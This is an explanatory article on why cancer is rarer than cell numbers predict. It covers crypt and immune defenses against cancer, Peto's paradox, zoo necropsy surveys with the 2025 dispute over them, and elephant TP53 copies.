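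The surveys of healthy tissue fit this idea, since driver mutations are far more widespread in the continuous cell sheets of the skin and esophagus than in the colon. But bowel cancer is more common worldwide than esophageal cancer, so confining early clones can't be enough by itself to prevent cancer.

Two more of Cairns's proposals concerned the stem cells, and the evidence for them is weaker. When a cell divides, each daughter receives one old strand of every DNA molecule and one new copy. Cairns suggested that the stem cell keeps the oldest strands and passes the newer ones to the transit cell, along with most of the copying errors. Experiments in mice support this "immortal strand" idea, but *Variation of mutational burden in healthy human tissues suggests non-random strand segregation* describes it as still controversial, partly because researchers often can't be sure which cells are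 stem cells and nobody knows how a cell would tell the strands apart.

Cairns also predicted that damaged stem cells would die instead of attempting a repair that could introduce errors. Frank cites experiments in which a single radiation hit seemed enough to kill cells near the base of mouse crypts. But *A Period of Grace* reports that stem cells in constantly renewing tissues resist mutation mainly through better DNA repair. Both findings could be true if they apply to different cells or doses.

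### How a line of cells weakens selection

In 2003 Martin Nowak, Franziska Michor and Yoh Iwasa built a mathematical model of how cells move up a crypt. As Zhao and Michor describe it, *N* cells form a row, with the stem cell at the left end and the open gut at the right. At each step one cell divides, and faster types divide more often. One daughter stays in its parent's place and the other takes the next place to the right. Every cell beyond it moves one place along, and the last cell drops off.

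Suppose a mutant arises in the tenth position. Its descendants can spread only to the right, however fast they divide. Whenever one of the nine cells on its left divides, the whole mutant group moves one place closer to the exit, and the mutants cannot move back by dividing. Eventually the last mutant drops off. But a mutant in the first position always takes over eventually, as long as it divides at all, because one of its daughters keeps that position.

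If a mutant is equally likely to appear anywhere in the row, its chance of taking over is therefore 1/*N*, whatever its advantage. In a well-mixed population, where a new cell can replace any other, the result is very different. A mutant that divides *r* times as fast as the rest then takes over with probability

(1 − 1/*r*) ÷ (1 − 1/*r*^*N*),

which becomes 1/*N* when *r* = 1. A column of cells in a human crypt is about 80 cells high, so the comparison for *N* = 80 is as follows.

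| Mutant's rate of division | Chance of takeover if well mixed | Chance of takeover in a line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 0.002% | 1.25% |
| Same as the others | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 10% faster | 9.1% | 1.25% |
| Twice as fast | 50% | 1.25% |

The layout makes a mutant that divides twice as fast 40 times less likely to take over. It also makes a slower-dividing mutant about 500 times more likely to take over, since selection no longer removes it. This is a drawback because a mutation that damages DNA repair might slow a cell's division and still make cancer more likely.

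The model also simplifies the base of the crypt by placing a single stem cell at the end of the row. Real crypts have several stem cells that compete with one another, so an advantage still matters among them.

Zhao and Michor made the model more realistic by letting the division rate vary along the column. Stem cells accumulated mutations more slowly when most division took place near the bottom, as in real crypts, than when it took place near the top.

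Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007), in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, reached a similar conclusion with a simulation that did not arrange the cells in a line. Stem cells produced transit cells, which matured through a fixed series of stages. A mutation that arose outside the stem cells never took over, even if it greatly sped up division. Each extra stage halved the risk, at any given time, that the tissue's average rate of division would double.

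The protection weakened when transit cells could sometimes replace themselves instead of moving on to the next stage. A mutation that stops cells from maturing has the same effect, since it turns short-lived cells into a lasting population. Loss of APC does this in the colon, which may be why it is so often the first genetic change in bowel cancer.

### What the immune system catches

More than 50 years ago, Lewis Thomas and Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the immune system finds and kills abnormal cells before they grow into tumors. Nearly every cell displays fragments of its own proteins on its surface, in holders called MHC class I molecules. Killer T cells can recognize a fragment of a mutated protein and destroy the cell that displays it. Natural killer cells respond to other signs, including surface proteins that appear when a cell's DNA is damaged.

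This theory of immune surveillance fell out of favor when mice born without a thymus, the organ in which T cells mature, got no more tumors than other mice. Researchers later realized that these mice still had some working T cells. *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (Shankaran et al., 2001), from Robert Schreiber's group at Washington University, therefore used mice with no working lymphocytes. The team injected some mice with a cancer-causing chemical and let others age without it. Some of the mice also lacked Stat1, a protein that cells need to respond to the immune signal interferon-gamma. Washington University's *Four Key Findings* gives the results.

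| Mice | Tumors after the chemical | Tumors without the chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19% | 2 of 11 by 15 months, both benign |
| No lymphocytes | 58% | 12 of 12 by 15 months, half of them cancerous |
| No lymphocytes and no Stat1 | 72% | 11 of 11 well before 15 months, six with breast cancers |

The difference between 58% and 72% could be due to chance, so lymphocytes and interferon-gamma probably act against these tumors through much the same mechanism. This immune defense also overlaps with p53. *Interferon-Gamma at the Crossroads of Tumor Immune Surveillance or Evasion* describes mice without p53 that developed tumors even faster when they also couldn't respond to interferon-gamma.

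Some immune defects have narrower effects. According to *A Tumor Profile in Primary Immune Deficiencies*, eight of 11 strains of immune-deficient mice in an earlier review had excess lymphomas, which are cancers of immune cells called lymphocytes. Only two had excess carcinomas, which are cancers of linings and glands, without excess lymphomas. People born with immune defects show a similar pattern. Immune disorders may cause more cancers of immune cells even if the immune system does little to prevent cancer in the colon or breast.

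Transplant patients provide a larger test, because they take drugs for life to stop their immune systems from rejecting the new organ. *Does the Immune System Naturally Protect Against Cancer?* (Corthay, 2014) reviews the main studies. Among nearly 6,000 kidney recipients in the Nordic countries, cancers of the colon, lung, bladder and prostate were two to five times as common as expected. Cancers of the lip, kidney and cervix, and skin cancers other than melanoma, were 10 to 30 times as common. Among 200,000 patients in another study, lymphoma was 12 times as common as in other people.

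Viruses cause many of these extra cancers. Most of the lymphomas contain the Epstein–Barr virus, so the drugs probably led to them by letting the virus spread. But a US study of 175,000 transplants also found higher rates of 32 kinds of cancer, including lung cancer and melanoma, which have no known viral cause. The drugs may cause some of the extra skin cancers directly, since at least one of them, azathioprine, makes DNA more vulnerable to sunlight.

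The immune system clearly prevents some cancers, but its effect varies greatly between types. Corthay, who supports the theory, concedes that nobody has yet convincingly shown immune cells destroying precancerous growths in a living body.

### How a defense selects the cells it can't stop

When a defense kills some of the cells in a varied population, the survivors are disproportionately those it doesn't affect. If they pass on whatever protected them, the next generation is harder to stop. Shankaran and colleagues demonstrated this by transplanting tumors between mice. Every tumor that had grown in a normal mouse grew again in another normal mouse. Of 20 tumors that had grown in mice without lymphocytes, normal mice rejected eight. Both kinds of tumor grew equally well in mice without lymphocytes, so the tumors from normal mice did better in normal mice because they descended from cells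 that had already survived an immune attack, not just because they were more vigorous.

Schreiber's group named this process immune editing. Some of the surviving tumors had low levels of TAP1, a protein that helps cells load fragments onto MHC class I molecules. When the team restored TAP1, normal mice rejected the tumors, but mice without lymphocytes still did not. This is strong evidence that those tumors had survived because they displayed fewer fragments.

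Human cancers show the same kind of selection. Corthay cites a survey of 4,742 tumors that identified 254 genes whose mutations appear to promote cancer. Four of those genes help cells display protein fragments. Losing MHC class I exposes a tumor to natural killer cells, which attack cells that display too little of it. But many cancers also release substances that suppress immune cells generally.

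Apoptosis favors cells that have lost p53 in much the same way. In tissue often exposed to toxic substances, damaged cells with working p53 die or stop dividing, which leaves room for those without it. *Broadening the spectrum of cancer genes under selection in human populations* suggests this is one reason TP53 mutants spread in the healthy esophagus.

Medicine can have the same effect. Panitumumab, a drug for bowel cancer, blocks a cell-surface receptor for growth signals. A cell whose KRAS is stuck on no longer needs those signals. In 2012 Luis Diaz and colleagues reported on 24 patients whose tumors had no detectable KRAS mutation when they began taking the drug. In nine of them, tumor DNA with KRAS mutations later appeared in the blood, usually after five to six months. The team calculated that the mutant cells had already been present when treatment began.

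A tumor plausibly contains drug-resistant cells before treatment begins, because it has so many cells. A tumor of a billion cells has gone through at least a billion divisions, so a mutation with a one in ten million chance per division will have arisen about a hundred times. The drug can then make the tumor resistant just by killing the cells that compete with the resistant ones, as Nowell foresaw in *The clonal evolution of tumor cell populations*. *Molecular damage in cancer* notes that treatment may also make a cancer more dangerous by selecting for cells without p53, which resist the drug and are closer to unrestrained growth.

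### Why several layers fail together

A cell's defenses share parts, so they can fail together. If they failed independently, a cell would very rarely lose them all. The p53 protein halts division after DNA damage, triggers apoptosis and enforces the limit that telomeres set on the number of divisions. Losing p53 therefore weakens all three defenses at once, which helps explain why about half of all human tumors have a mutation in TP53, the gene that encodes it.

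Losing one defense can also speed up the loss of the next. Zhao and Michor assume that a normal colon cell with one working copy of APC loses that copy once in every 100,000 to 10 million divisions. In a cell with unstable chromosomes, the rate can be as high as once in 100 divisions. At that rate, the cell is at least a thousand times more likely to lose the copy at each division. The instability can have the same effect on other genes with only one working copy left.

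Natural selection has left these weaknesses in place largely because most cancers occur after people have had their children. A gene variant that prevented bowel cancer at 75 would add few descendants, so selection would probably remove it if it also reduced fertility at 25 by even 1%. *Minimising mutation load as a mechanism for low-dose hyper-radiosensitivity and induced radioresistance* notes an exception for species that invest heavily in their young, because a parent's death can still reduce the offspring's chances.

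Selection can favor a variant that causes cancer late in life if it is beneficial earlier. *Broadening the spectrum of cancer genes under selection in human populations* describes a study of Utah women born before 1930 who carried harmful mutations in BRCA1 or BRCA2, two DNA-repair genes. These women had more children than other women and higher death rates after their reproductive years. Attempts to confirm the finding have had mixed results, so it is only a possible example.

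### What stronger defenses cost

A stronger defense can also damage the body, because removing every doubtful cell also removes some that the body can't easily replace. In 2002 Stuart Tyner and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive. The mice got very few tumors, but their lives were about a fifth shorter than those of normal mice, and their bones weakened and their organs shrank early. Overactive p53 may have killed stem cells that the body needed for repair, or stopped them from dividing.

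Whether a stronger defense speeds up aging depends on how it works. In *Peto's Paradox*, Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017) contrast these mice with a "super p53" strain that had extra copies of the normal gene under its normal controls. Those mice also resisted cancer, but they aged at the usual rate. Their p53 was no more active than usual until damage occurred, and then it responded more strongly. Elephants also have extra copies of this gene.

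Permanent arrest has a different drawback. Senescent cells can't divide, but they stay alive and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. In the short term, these substances can help wounds heal and can attract immune cells that clear away the senescent cells. But senescent cells accumulate in older bodies, and long-lasting inflammation can promote growth and mutation in neighboring cells.

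Tollis and colleagues add that repair and immune defense probably use energy that an animal could otherwise put into growth or reproduction. A wild mouse is likely to die young from another cause, such as a predator, so it gains little from preventing cancers that would develop later in life.

The immune system's main limitation is that cancer cells are the body's own cells, with only a few altered proteins. Most T cells that react to normal proteins die while maturing, and molecular brakes restrain others later. Failure of these safeguards can cause an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes, in which T cells destroy the cells that make insulin.

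Drugs that release two of the immune system's brakes, PD-1 and CTLA-4, can shrink tumors, but they also expose healthy organs to attack. In a 2015 trial in advanced melanoma, James Larkin and colleagues recorded severe side effects in 16% of patients who took a drug against PD-1 alone and in 55% of those who took it with a drug against CTLA-4. Common ones included bowel inflammation.

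## Does cancer risk rise with body size and lifespan?

Within a species, cancer risk rises with size and age. Older people get far more cancer than younger ones, tall people get somewhat more than short ones, and cancer kills a larger share of big dogs than of small dogs. Between species, the pattern almost disappears. An elephant weighs over a thousand times as much as a rock hyrax, a rabbit-sized relative, and lives about three times as long, but the two get cancer about equally often. This mismatch is called Peto's paradox, after the British epidemiologist Richard Peto, who described it in the 1970s. Biologists began to openly dispute whether the paradox exists in 2025.

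### Age, height and dog breeds

Age affects cancer risk most. The cancer death rates that Armitage and Doll studied rose with about the fifth or sixth power of age, so the rate at 60 was about 32 to 64 times the rate at 30. In dogs, the rise takes years instead of decades. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* (da Silva, 2026) cites figures for 82 breeds in which cancer accounted for 12% of deaths at age two, 39% at seven and 41% at ten. These shares understate the rise in risk because deaths from other causes also become more common with age.

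Height has a much smaller effect, so it takes a very large study to measure it. Green, Cairns and colleagues (2011), in *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, followed almost 1.3 million middle-aged British women for a median of about nine years, and 97,376 of them developed cancer. Cancer incidence was 16% higher for each additional 10 centimeters of height. It rose with height for 15 of the 17 types of cancer examined, and adjusting for income, drinking, childbearing and other factors hardly changed the result. The effect was weaker in smokers (11%) than in women who had never smoked (19%), mainly because height made little difference to the cancers that smoking causes.

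Taller women have more cells, and their cancer risk is higher by about as much as we would expect from the extra cells. If taller women were scaled-up copies of shorter ones, the number of cells would grow with the cube of height. But tall people tend to be slimmer for their height, so the square may be closer. The increases in risk that Green and colleagues measured mostly fall between the two.

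| Average height | Measured cancer rate (shortest group = 1) | If risk grew with height squared | If risk grew with height cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 157 cm | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 160 cm | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 165 cm | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| 169 cm | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 174 cm | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.47 |

The match doesn't prove that cell number is the cause, because height also reflects childhood nutrition and growth hormones, which could affect cancer in other ways. But the relation is consistent. Green and colleagues found much the same in ten other studies from Europe, North America, Australasia and Asia. *The association between body height and cancer* (Krieg, Roderburg and colleagues, 2022) covers 784,192 German outpatients. Cancer incidence was about 25% higher in women over 180 centimeters than in women of 160 centimeters or less. Among men the difference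 was about 60%.

Dogs vary far more in size than people do. Da Silva found that in modern European breeds, cancer's share of deaths rises from 17% at 10 kilograms to 29% at 50 kilograms. The share is only 1.7 times as high in dogs five times as heavy, possibly because large dogs die younger. Each extra 10 kilograms shortens a breed's life by about 0.87 years, so a 50-kilogram breed has about 3.5 fewer years in which to develop cancer than a 10-kilogram breed. The biologist Leonard Nunney concluded that a model with four mutations fits the dog data, and in that model lifetime risk rises with the fourth power of lifespan. If the small breed lives 14 years and the large one 10.5, the shorter life would cut the risk to 0.75^4, or about 32%. Five times the cells at 32% of the risk gives 1.6 times as much cancer, close to the measured 1.7.

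Breeders created giant dog breeds so recently that these breeds may not have had time to evolve cancer defenses to match their size. To test this, da Silva compared modern breeds with ancient ones such as the basenji and the chow chow. Ancient breeds lived 1.3 years longer than modern breeds of the same weight and had smaller litters, as expected if they had evolved a defense that diverts resources from reproduction. Among ancient breeds, the share of deaths from cancer seemed to fall with size, but only three of these breeds had cancer records.

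Nunney argued that selection could not improve large breeds' defenses against cancer because dogs breed before most of their cancers appear. Da Silva counters that cancer already accounts for 34% of deaths at age six, when many dogs are still breeding.

### How much cancer should an elephant get?

A simple calculation gives an expected risk for any number of cells. Suppose that each cell has the same small chance *p* of turning cancerous during an animal's life, whatever happens to the other cells. One cell stays healthy with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* cells stay healthy with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one turns cancerous is therefore

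*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates the formula with a *p* of one in a million, which gives these risks:

| Number of cells | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

If every cell has the same independent chance *p* of becoming cancerous over a lifetime, the body's cancer risk first grows in proportion to the number of cells and then levels off near certainty. About 39% of Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives, according to AACR's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*. For a body with 7 trillion nucleated cells, that corresponds to a *p* of about one in 14 trillion.

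Peto compared mice with people, who have about a thousand times as many cells and live more than 30 times as long. If a mouse had a 1% risk of cancer, an animal with a thousand times as many equally risky cells would have a risk of 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%, even if it lived no longer than the mouse. In Nunney's model in *Resolving Peto's paradox* (2020), a 1% risk in a mouse likewise becomes 100% at the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale. The real risk in laboratory mice is higher than 1%, since cancer is a common cause of death among them. In 1977 Peto wrote that "some concomitant of our evolved ability to grow big" and live long was presumably involved.

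The formula for *P* leaves out time. In the multistage model, lifetime risk rises in proportion to the number of cells and to a high power of lifespan. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives Peto's approximation for the intrinsic cancer risk of a species:

*K* ≈ *D* × *t*^6

Here *D* is the species' maximum body size and *t* its maximum lifespan. Doubling the size doubles *K*, and doubling the lifespan multiplies *K* by 2^6, or 64.

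Lynch applies the formula to elephants and rock hyraxes. An elephant weighs about 4,800 kilograms and a hyrax 3.6, so the factor for size is 4,800 ÷ 3.6, or about 1,333. The elephant lives about 3.16 times as long, and 3.16^6 is about 1,000. Multiplying the two gives an intrinsic risk about 1.3 million times as high. (Lynch's commentary has 13 million, but that figure depends on a factor of 13,333 where the division gives 1,333.)

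*K* compares species and is not a probability, but it can be converted into a number of tumors. Lynch estimates that about 4.5% of both hyraxes and elephants have cancer. If tumors arise independently, that means an average of 0.046 cancers per hyrax. An elephant with equally vulnerable cells would then develop about 60,000 separate cancers in its lifetime.

The sixth power is the least certain part of this estimate, because we can't infer the number of steps from the age curve. If cancer took three steps instead of six, the factor for lifespan would fall from 1,000 to about 32, and the elephant's intrinsic risk would still be about 42,000 times the hyrax's. Even without the lifespan factor, the elephant's greater size would lead to about 60 cancers.

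Some biologists think there was never a reason to expect such a rise. Kempes, West and Pepper (2020), in *Paradox resolved*, argue that cancers take longer to develop in larger mammals because of how metabolism changes with body size. By their calculation, this delay grows with size about as fast as lifespan does, so lifetime risk should stay level. Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, calls the paradox circular, since animals could only have become large and long-lived by resisting cancer. He adds that lifetime risk also depends on what else kills the animals, and when. Neither argument implies that an elephant's cells are as likely to become cancerous as a hyrax's, so the disagreement is over whether the difference is surprising.

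### What zoo records show

To test the prediction, researchers need necropsies (post-mortem examinations of animals) from many species, and zoos have most of them. In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues examined 832 necropsy reports from 36 mammal species and found no link between cancer deaths and either body size or lifespan. Some of their data came from San Diego Zoo necropsies of 1964–1978, when procedures were less standardized, according to a later analysis, *Lifetime cancer prevalence and life history traits in mammals*. That analysis reexamined the records and excluded animals that had died before their first birthday, because including them would make cancer look rarer than it is.

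Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, analysed data on 110,148 adult zoo mammals of 191 species, including post-mortem records for 11,840. They counted a cancer only if a pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. In their model, a species twice as heavy had a risk about 3% lower. The risk rose from 2.8% to 3.7% when adult life expectancy doubled from 16 to 32 years, whereas the sixth-power rule would predict a 64-fold rise. Neither effect was statistically significant.

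Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation in cancer risk between species in that survey. Cancer contributed to the deaths of 57% of the kowaris (small carnivorous marsupials) that pathologists examined, but none of the 196 blackbuck antelopes. Mammals that often eat other mammals had especially high rates of cancer death, perhaps because viruses in raw meat cause some of their cancers.

A 2024 survey by Bulls and colleagues covered many more species but few animals from each. Lynch, a co-author, reports that it drew on 9,631 necropsies from 1,060 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Cancer rose with body mass and lifespan in amphibians but not in the other groups.

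*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) has the largest collection of necropsies so far, with 16,049 records from 99 zoos, aquariums and similar institutions. It studied 292 species with at least 20 necropsies each. For every tenfold increase in body mass, the share of animals with any tumor, benign or malignant, rose by 2.1 percentage points. The share with a malignant tumor rose by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance.

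The journal version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), found that malignancy rose with body mass only when it controlled for the length of pregnancy. Species with long pregnancies tend to be large and to get fewer cancers, so a comparison that ignores pregnancy length hides part of the effect of size.

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) then applied a different statistical model to the data for 263 of these species. They found that malignant tumors were more common in larger species of amphibians, of lizards and snakes, of birds and of mammals.

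| Survey | Necropsies and species | Statistical method | Cancer and body size | Cancer and lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abegglen and colleagues, 2015 | 832 from 36 mammals | Logistic regression | No link | No link |
| Vincze and colleagues, 2021 | 11,840 from 191 mammals | Regression on proportions, adjusted for ancestry | No significant link | No significant link |
| Bulls and colleagues, 2024 | 9,631 from 1,060 vertebrates | Regression on counts, adjusted for ancestry | Rise in amphibians only | Rise in amphibians only |
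| *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, 2025 | 16,049 from 292 vertebrates | Weighted regression on proportions, adjusted for ancestry | Rise, but for malignant tumors only after allowing for pregnancy | Very slight rise for all tumors in the 2023 version, none for malignant ones |
| Butler and colleagues, 2025 | The same collection, 263 vertebrates | Regression on counts, adjusted for ancestry | Rise in all four groups | No significant link |

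### Why the choice of method changes the answer

Related species are not independent evidence. Lynch gives the example of four species that all have little cancer because they inherited a good defense from one ancestor. That defense evolved once, so it should count as one observation. Abegglen's team used ordinary logistic regression, which would count it as four. The later surveys all correct for this by using a family tree of the species.

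Small samples are also a problem because they can miss cancer entirely. Across the species in Compton and colleagues' data, the median share of animals with a malignant tumor was 3.2%, according to AACR's *Why Elephants Don't Get Cancer but Ferrets Do*. In a species with that rate, 20 necropsies would find no malignancy about 52% of the time (0.968^20), while 200 necropsies would find none about once in 670 times. A zero from 20 animals is therefore much weaker evidence of a low cancer rate than a zero from 200, but an analysis that first converts each species' record to a percentage treats both as 0%. Researchers can give the larger sample more weight, as Compton and colleagues did, but the usual method still assumes that the percentages follow a bell curve around the trend, when real cancer rates cluster at or near zero.

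Butler and colleagues instead modeled the number of malignant tumors in each species and included the number of necropsies as a separate factor. They argue that percentages also suit models of evolution poorly, since a percentage depends partly on the number of necropsies, which isn't a trait that evolves. But da Silva argues that a cancer death rate can be treated as an evolving trait because it reflects a balance between a species' vulnerability to cancer and its investment in defenses.

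The methods also measure change differently. A rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of two percentage points or a doubling, depending on the scale. Compton and colleagues estimated the change in percentage points. Butler and colleagues used a model that estimates how many times more common tumors become as size increases, so a small absolute rise in a rare disease can look substantial.

The answer may also depend on which outcome is counted. Body size need not have the same effect on benign growths found after death, malignant tumors and fatal cancers.

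### The dispute of 2025

Butler and colleagues found a modest rise in malignant tumors with body mass in birds and mammals. The slope relating the two on logarithmic scales was 0.126, so a species ten times as heavy has 10^0.126, or 1.34, times as many malignant tumors. For a size difference like the one between the hyrax and the elephant, this slope predicts 2.5 times as many, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 4.9. If tumors rose in proportion to mass, which would be a slope of 1, there would be 1,333 times as many. Butler and colleagues concluded that Peto's paradox is false because they took it to mean that cancer and body size are unrelated, which any reliable rise would refute.

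Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Butler's team had misunderstood the paradox. Peto, they argued, calculated that people should get vastly more cancer than mice and saw that they don't. He never claimed that risk stays flat as size increases, so a slight rise doesn't resolve the puzzle. Simons made the same objection using Butler and colleagues' graph, which he reads as a rise from about 2.5% to about 7% over a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. If risk followed cell number, it would have risen from 2.5% to practically 100% long before the end of that range.

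Compton's team and Simons have the better case on what Peto meant, since his argument was about the size of the predicted rise. But Butler and colleagues were not the first to use the other definition. Vincze and colleagues had already described the paradox as an apparent lack of association, and *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, written by several of the people who signed the reply, describes the small rise it found as "contrary to Peto's paradox" in its abstract. Lynch concludes that the paradox is false in the strict sense but still true in the relaxed one.

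The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Simons converts Butler and colleagues' result to about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in mass, which lies between two of the estimates he takes from Compton and colleagues. Butler and colleagues also accept that large birds and mammals have much less cancer than expected for their size. Nobody in the dispute claims that risk rises in proportion to the number of cells.

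Butler and colleagues found fewer malignant tumors in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly. They estimate that the Asian elephant's history of rapid size change is associated with a 56% lower rate of malignant tumors, about the rate they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger. They infer that lineages that grew large quickly also evolved better defenses against cancer. Compton and colleagues object that the measure counts shrinking as well as growing, and that a lineage that grew quickly might outpace its defenses for a while, as da Silva suspects giant dog breeds did. The inference is therefore less certain than the finding that cancer risk rises with body size.

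The cancer rate in elephants is also disputed. Butler and colleagues found no evidence that Asian elephants get exceptionally little cancer. Compton and colleagues reply that earlier studies had already reported tumors of some kind in about 41% of them, with figures for malignant tumors between 0.4% and 14.6%. Given that range, the 4.5% in Lynch's comparison can only be approximate. Even at 14.6%, an elephant would have only about 3.4 times as many cancers as a hyrax, and the prediction would still be almost 400,000 times too high.

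*Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Vincze and colleagues' survey, reanalyzed the data to check how firm the trends were. It treated each group of animals separately, using Bayesian models that estimate a range of plausible values for each effect. In Compton and colleagues' data, malignant tumors became more common with body mass in mammals and amphibians. In Vincze and colleagues' data on mammals, cancer deaths fell slightly with body mass. Lifespan had no clear effect in mammals or birds.

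Dujon and colleagues then tested how the results would change if zoos had examined different numbers of animals from each species. They kept each species' observed cancer rate, shuffled the numbers of necropsies among the species, and reran the analysis 50 times. The rise in malignant tumors among mammals was statistically significant in 42 runs, but the rise among birds was significant in only eight to twelve, depending on the dataset. One of the two measures of cancer deaths fell significantly with size in 45 runs, and the other in 30.

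Larger animals may get more tumors but die of cancer less often. Many tumors never kill the animal, and a tumor may have to grow bigger to kill a large one. Zoos may also take better care of their large animals. Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, but they expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than expected from their number of cells.

The dispute has barely changed how the paradox is usually described. The review *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies* (2026) still presents it as the lack of a positive relationship between cancer and body size or lifespan, then adds the safer statement that cancer does not rise in proportion to either.

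### Limits of the zoo data

Zoo animals eat, move and breed differently from wild ones, and usually live longer. Butler and colleagues note that short-lived species tend to gain proportionally more years in captivity than long-lived ones. This could give small animals extra cancers and make any rise in cancer risk with body size look smaller. But in Compton and colleagues' 2023 data, most animals with tumors died before their species' average lifespan, so extra years are unlikely to be the main cause of those tumors.

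Contraceptives are another possible cause of the high cancer rates in carnivores, because zoos give them to females and some can promote cancer. But Vincze and colleagues compared the sexes in carnivore species and found no difference in cancer deaths, so contraceptives can't be the main reason.

Vincze and colleagues also warn that their records probably miss many early tumors and leukemias. All the surveys combine different types of cancer, which may need different numbers of mutations and could follow different trends. The 39% lifetime figure for Americans is not comparable with these percentages, because it counts diagnoses during life, while the surveys count what pathologists found after death.

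These biases could create or hide a twofold trend like the one Butler and colleagues found, but they could hardly hide a thousandfold trend, because with a trend that steep, nearly every large animal in the surveys would have had cancer.

The evidence is thinnest for the largest animals. Lynch estimates that researchers have surveyed only about 1.3% of vertebrate species for cancer, mostly in zoos. In the mammal data that Dujon and colleagues reanalyzed, the heaviest species weighed 4,800 kilograms. No zoo keeps blue whales, which can weigh more than 100,000 kilograms.

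## How did large and long-lived animals lower their risk?

Large and long-lived animals have different defenses against cancer. Elephant cells are unusually quick to destroy themselves after DNA damage, bowhead whale cells repair their DNA unusually well, and naked mole-rat cells stop dividing early as they become crowded. Across mammals, cells also collect mutations more slowly in species that live longer. Tollis and colleagues expect that many more defenses exist, because large bodies evolved separately in 10 of the 11 orders of placental mammals. These defenses probably all evolved because animals that got cancer young left fewer offspring than those that didn't.

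### Why bigger bodies should have more barriers

Leonard Nunney set out the evolutionary argument in 1999 using the multistage model, in which a cell turns cancerous only after *k* changes. Each defense the cell must lose adds at least one change, so an animal lineage can lower its risk by evolving more such defenses.

Some invented numbers show how much a barrier lowers the risk of cancer. Suppose each change has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of happening in any one cell. The formula *N* × (*ut*)^*k* ÷ *k*! then gives the average number of cancers per animal by the end of its breeding years.

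| Animal | Cells | Breeding ends at | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse-sized | 1 billion | 2 years | 0.2 | 0.000001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Human-sized | 1 trillion | 40 years | 80,000 | 11 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Whale-sized | 1,000 trillion | 100 years | 500 million | 170,000 | 42 | 0.008 |

If a cancer took only three changes, human-sized animals would average 11 cancers before age 40, and few would raise any young. A mutation in an egg or sperm that added a fourth barrier would save nearly every animal that inherited it. A fifth barrier would save only about one animal in a thousand, so selection for it would be very weak. The whale-sized animal would still average 42 cancers with four barriers, so selection for a fifth would be strong in its lineage.

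Selection among animals compounds each generation, as selection among cells does, but an animal generation takes years. Suppose cancer kills 5% of animals before they breed, and a variant prevents all of those deaths. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95 per generation. A variant that starts in one animal in a thousand reaches half the population after about 135 generations, or some 3,400 years if a generation takes 25 years. If cancer kills only 0.1% before they breed, the same spread takes about 6,900 generations, or more than 170,000 years. A variant that prevented those deaths but reduced births by 0.2% would not spread.

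Maciak (2022), in *Cell size, body size and Peto's paradox*, draws two predictions from Nunney's work. Within a species, larger individuals should get more cancer, because they have more cells but the same barriers to cancer. Across species, cancer rates should not rise with body size, because those barriers have evolved along with it. Both predictions roughly hold, the first for taller people and the second for zoo animals. Caulin and Maley (2011), in *Peto's Paradox: evolution's prescription for cancer prevention*, add that selection should suppress cancer through a species' normal breeding years, however long those last, so species should have similar cancer rates at the same relative age.

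The most direct test of Nunney's argument is to count the changes needed to turn a cell cancerous. In 2004 Annapoorni Rangarajan and colleagues did this with fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue. Mouse fibroblasts needed two changes and human fibroblasts needed five, as the argument predicts. The elephant's extra genes also seem to fit the argument, but the bowhead whale does not.

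### Elephants: more copies of TP53

People have one TP53 gene, in two copies. *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues, 2015) reports at least 20 such genes in the African elephant, or 40 copies. One has the usual structure, and the other 19 are retrogenes, which arise when a cell writes an RNA transcript of a gene back into its DNA. The rock hyrax has only the original gene, so the extra ones arose after the elephant and hyrax lineages separated, 54 to 65 million years ago.

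To test whether the extra genes matter, Abegglen's team exposed white blood cells to radiation, counted how many had destroyed themselves 18 hours later, and subtracted the number that died without radiation. The comparison included cells from people with Li–Fraumeni syndrome, who have only one working copy of TP53.

| Source of the cells | TP53 copies | Extra cell death after radiation |
|---|---|---|
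| 10 people with Li–Fraumeni syndrome | 1 working | 2.7% |
| 10 healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| 1 African elephant, tested three times | 40 | 14.6% |

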